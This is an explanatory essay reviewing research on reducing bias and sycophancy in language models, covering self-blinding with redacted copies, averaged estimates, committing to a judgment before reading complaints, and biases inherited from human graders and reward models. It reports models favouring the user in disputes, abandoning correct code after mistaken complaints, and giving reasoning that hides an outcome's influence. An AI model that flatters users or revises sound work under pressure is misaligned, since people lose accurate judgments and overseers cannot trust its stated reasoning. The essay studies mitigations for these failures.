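Unlike a person, who can't unlearn an outcome, a model can send the same case to a new copy of itself with the outcome left out. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this approach with race and gender rather than outcomes. They adapted 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, from an earlier dataset and varied the person's race and gender to make 520 prompts. A version of each decision without those details showed how the model answered when it didn't know them.

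The researchers measured how far each answer was from the blind one in logits, or natural logarithms of the odds of "yes". A difference of 3.85 logits turns even odds into about 47 to 1, but barely changes an answer that was already nearly certain. These are the average distances:

| What the model was asked to do | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide, with no further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
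| Avoid discriminating | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if it did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Use only a redacted version shown in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Telling the models to ignore the details partly reduced their average preference for some groups, but moved individual answers further from the blind ones. For example, both models became more likely to say "yes" overall. A developer who checked only whether groups were treated equally could miss this shift.

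When the model instead received an answer from a copy that had seen only the redacted case, it usually followed that answer. Its final answers were closer to the blind answers than when it had no instruction, and the researchers found no significant preference for any group. They supplied properly redacted requests in that test. When GPT-4.1 wrote its own requests, it left gendered pronouns in 18–33% of cases, depending on the instruction.

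Consulting the copy was less effective against favouritism towards the user. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as roommates arguing over washing-up, and varied which side was the user's and which came first, making 240 prompts. Both models strongly favoured the user. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other side. Consulting a blinded copy reduced the favouritism, but GPT-4.1 followed the copy's answer 83% of the time when that answer supported the user and 76% when it did not. The copy's answer is on record, so people can see when the model overrules it.

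These experiments tested race, gender and the user's identity, not outcomes, and used two fairly old models. The results are good evidence that withholding information works differently from telling a model to ignore it, but the same instructions might not fail as badly with newer models or when the information is about outcomes.

### Several estimates, or one made early

Asking a model for several estimates and averaging them does not reliably reduce bias. Jhang asked models for five weighted estimates in one reply and compared the weighted average with a single direct answer. The study's 45 planned tests covered several biases, and some of the tests made this comparison. Only one of the 45 showed an effect clearly larger than the minimum size Jhang had set in advance, and in that test the five estimates did worse.

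In that test, the prompt stated that an outcome had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's average error by 10.7 points but reduced Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2. In a separate experiment on probability problems, merely asking for weights raised the error by 2.75 points, while using the weights in the average changed it by only about 0.05. Five numbers written in one reply also depend on one another, unlike five independent opinions.

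Recording a judgment early has better support. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) had models write down their main claims, evidence and confidence before reading a user's complaint. In one set of code reviews, mistaken complaints led Gemini 4.0 Argon to spoil correct work in 8.9% of cases without this record and in none with it. For the weaker Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 28.4% to zero. Writing the same record after reading the complaint had very little of this benefit.

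This resembles asking human graders for an estimate before they learn the outcome. But a patient's death, unlike a mistaken complaint about correct work, gives graders a reason to change their estimate of how he would have done without surgery.

### Using the outcome without letting it bias the estimate

A blinded copy can give the wrong answer to a counterfactual question, although its answer was the fair one in Christian and Mazor's loan decisions. In the surgery example, a model that used the answer of a copy that wasn't told about the man's death would answer 50% instead of 30%, the same mistake a blinded human grader would make.

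The copy could instead estimate, without learning of the death, how common strong and weak patients are and how each type fares with and without surgery. The outcome should not change these figures. A computer could then combine them with the fact that he died to calculate the 30%. The death would affect the answer only through this calculation, so it could not make surgery look more dangerous in hindsight.

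Current models are well suited to the arithmetic. Jhang's base-rate problems call for similar updating and state all the figures, and models that answered them directly made very small errors. Deciding beforehand which hidden conditions matter is harder. If a post-mortem finds an infection that the blinded copy never considered, someone has to add it, preferably by asking another blinded copy how common such infections are and how often they kill patients with and without surgery. Nobody seems to have tested this procedure.

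If a copy that knows about the death answers 60%, the difference from 30% might be bias, or the copy might have used a relevant fact that the blinded one missed. Asking for its reasons could help show which, although Li's results show that an outcome can influence an answer even when the stated reasoning shows no sign of it.

Both copies have still learned from their training data how famous events turned out, including that the Cuban missile crisis ended peacefully. Disguising the details may not help, since GPT-5.5 identified the year of every undated pre-2025 economic snapshot for which it gave an answer. Jia points to projects that train models only on text from before a chosen date. Such a model could give a genuine foresight estimate if its training data contained no later text.

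### Biases inherited from people

Malberg and colleagues think human biases probably enter models through training, including training on human feedback. If human graders prefer answers that call a death avoidable, a model trained on their choices may rate such answers higher when it is later used as a grader. Training another system on those ratings could then pass on the bias, even if no person repeats the original mistake.

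There is evidence that models reproduce human patterns of judgment, but little about which stage of training produces them. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that some models judged negligence by ordinary people's intuitions instead of Learned Hand's cost-benefit rule. Like people, these models gave priority to what others usually do, and they were more sensitive to it than people were. Models could have learned this from books and websites before any preference training. They could also learn hindsight bias from such text, because most writing about a war or disaster comes from people who knew how it ended.

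Reward models can inherit graders' biases most directly, because they are trained to predict what graders prefer. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested language-model graders for 12 biases, including preferences for longer answers and for answers that appeal to authority. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong reward model, were both highly susceptible to several of them. The 12 biases did not include hindsight or outcome bias.

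Researchers could look for the source of the bias by giving a model the same counterfactual questions before and after preference training, with the outcome stated in some prompts and omitted from others. The questions would need to come from simulated worlds, which can be rerun to measure how much the outcome should change the answer. If the outcome shifts the model's answers too much even before preference training, replacing the human graders will not remove the bias. If this happens only after preference training, developers could look for the cause in the preference data and retrain the model on ratings from graders who had not seen the outcome, at least for questions where the outcome reveals nothing about the alternative.
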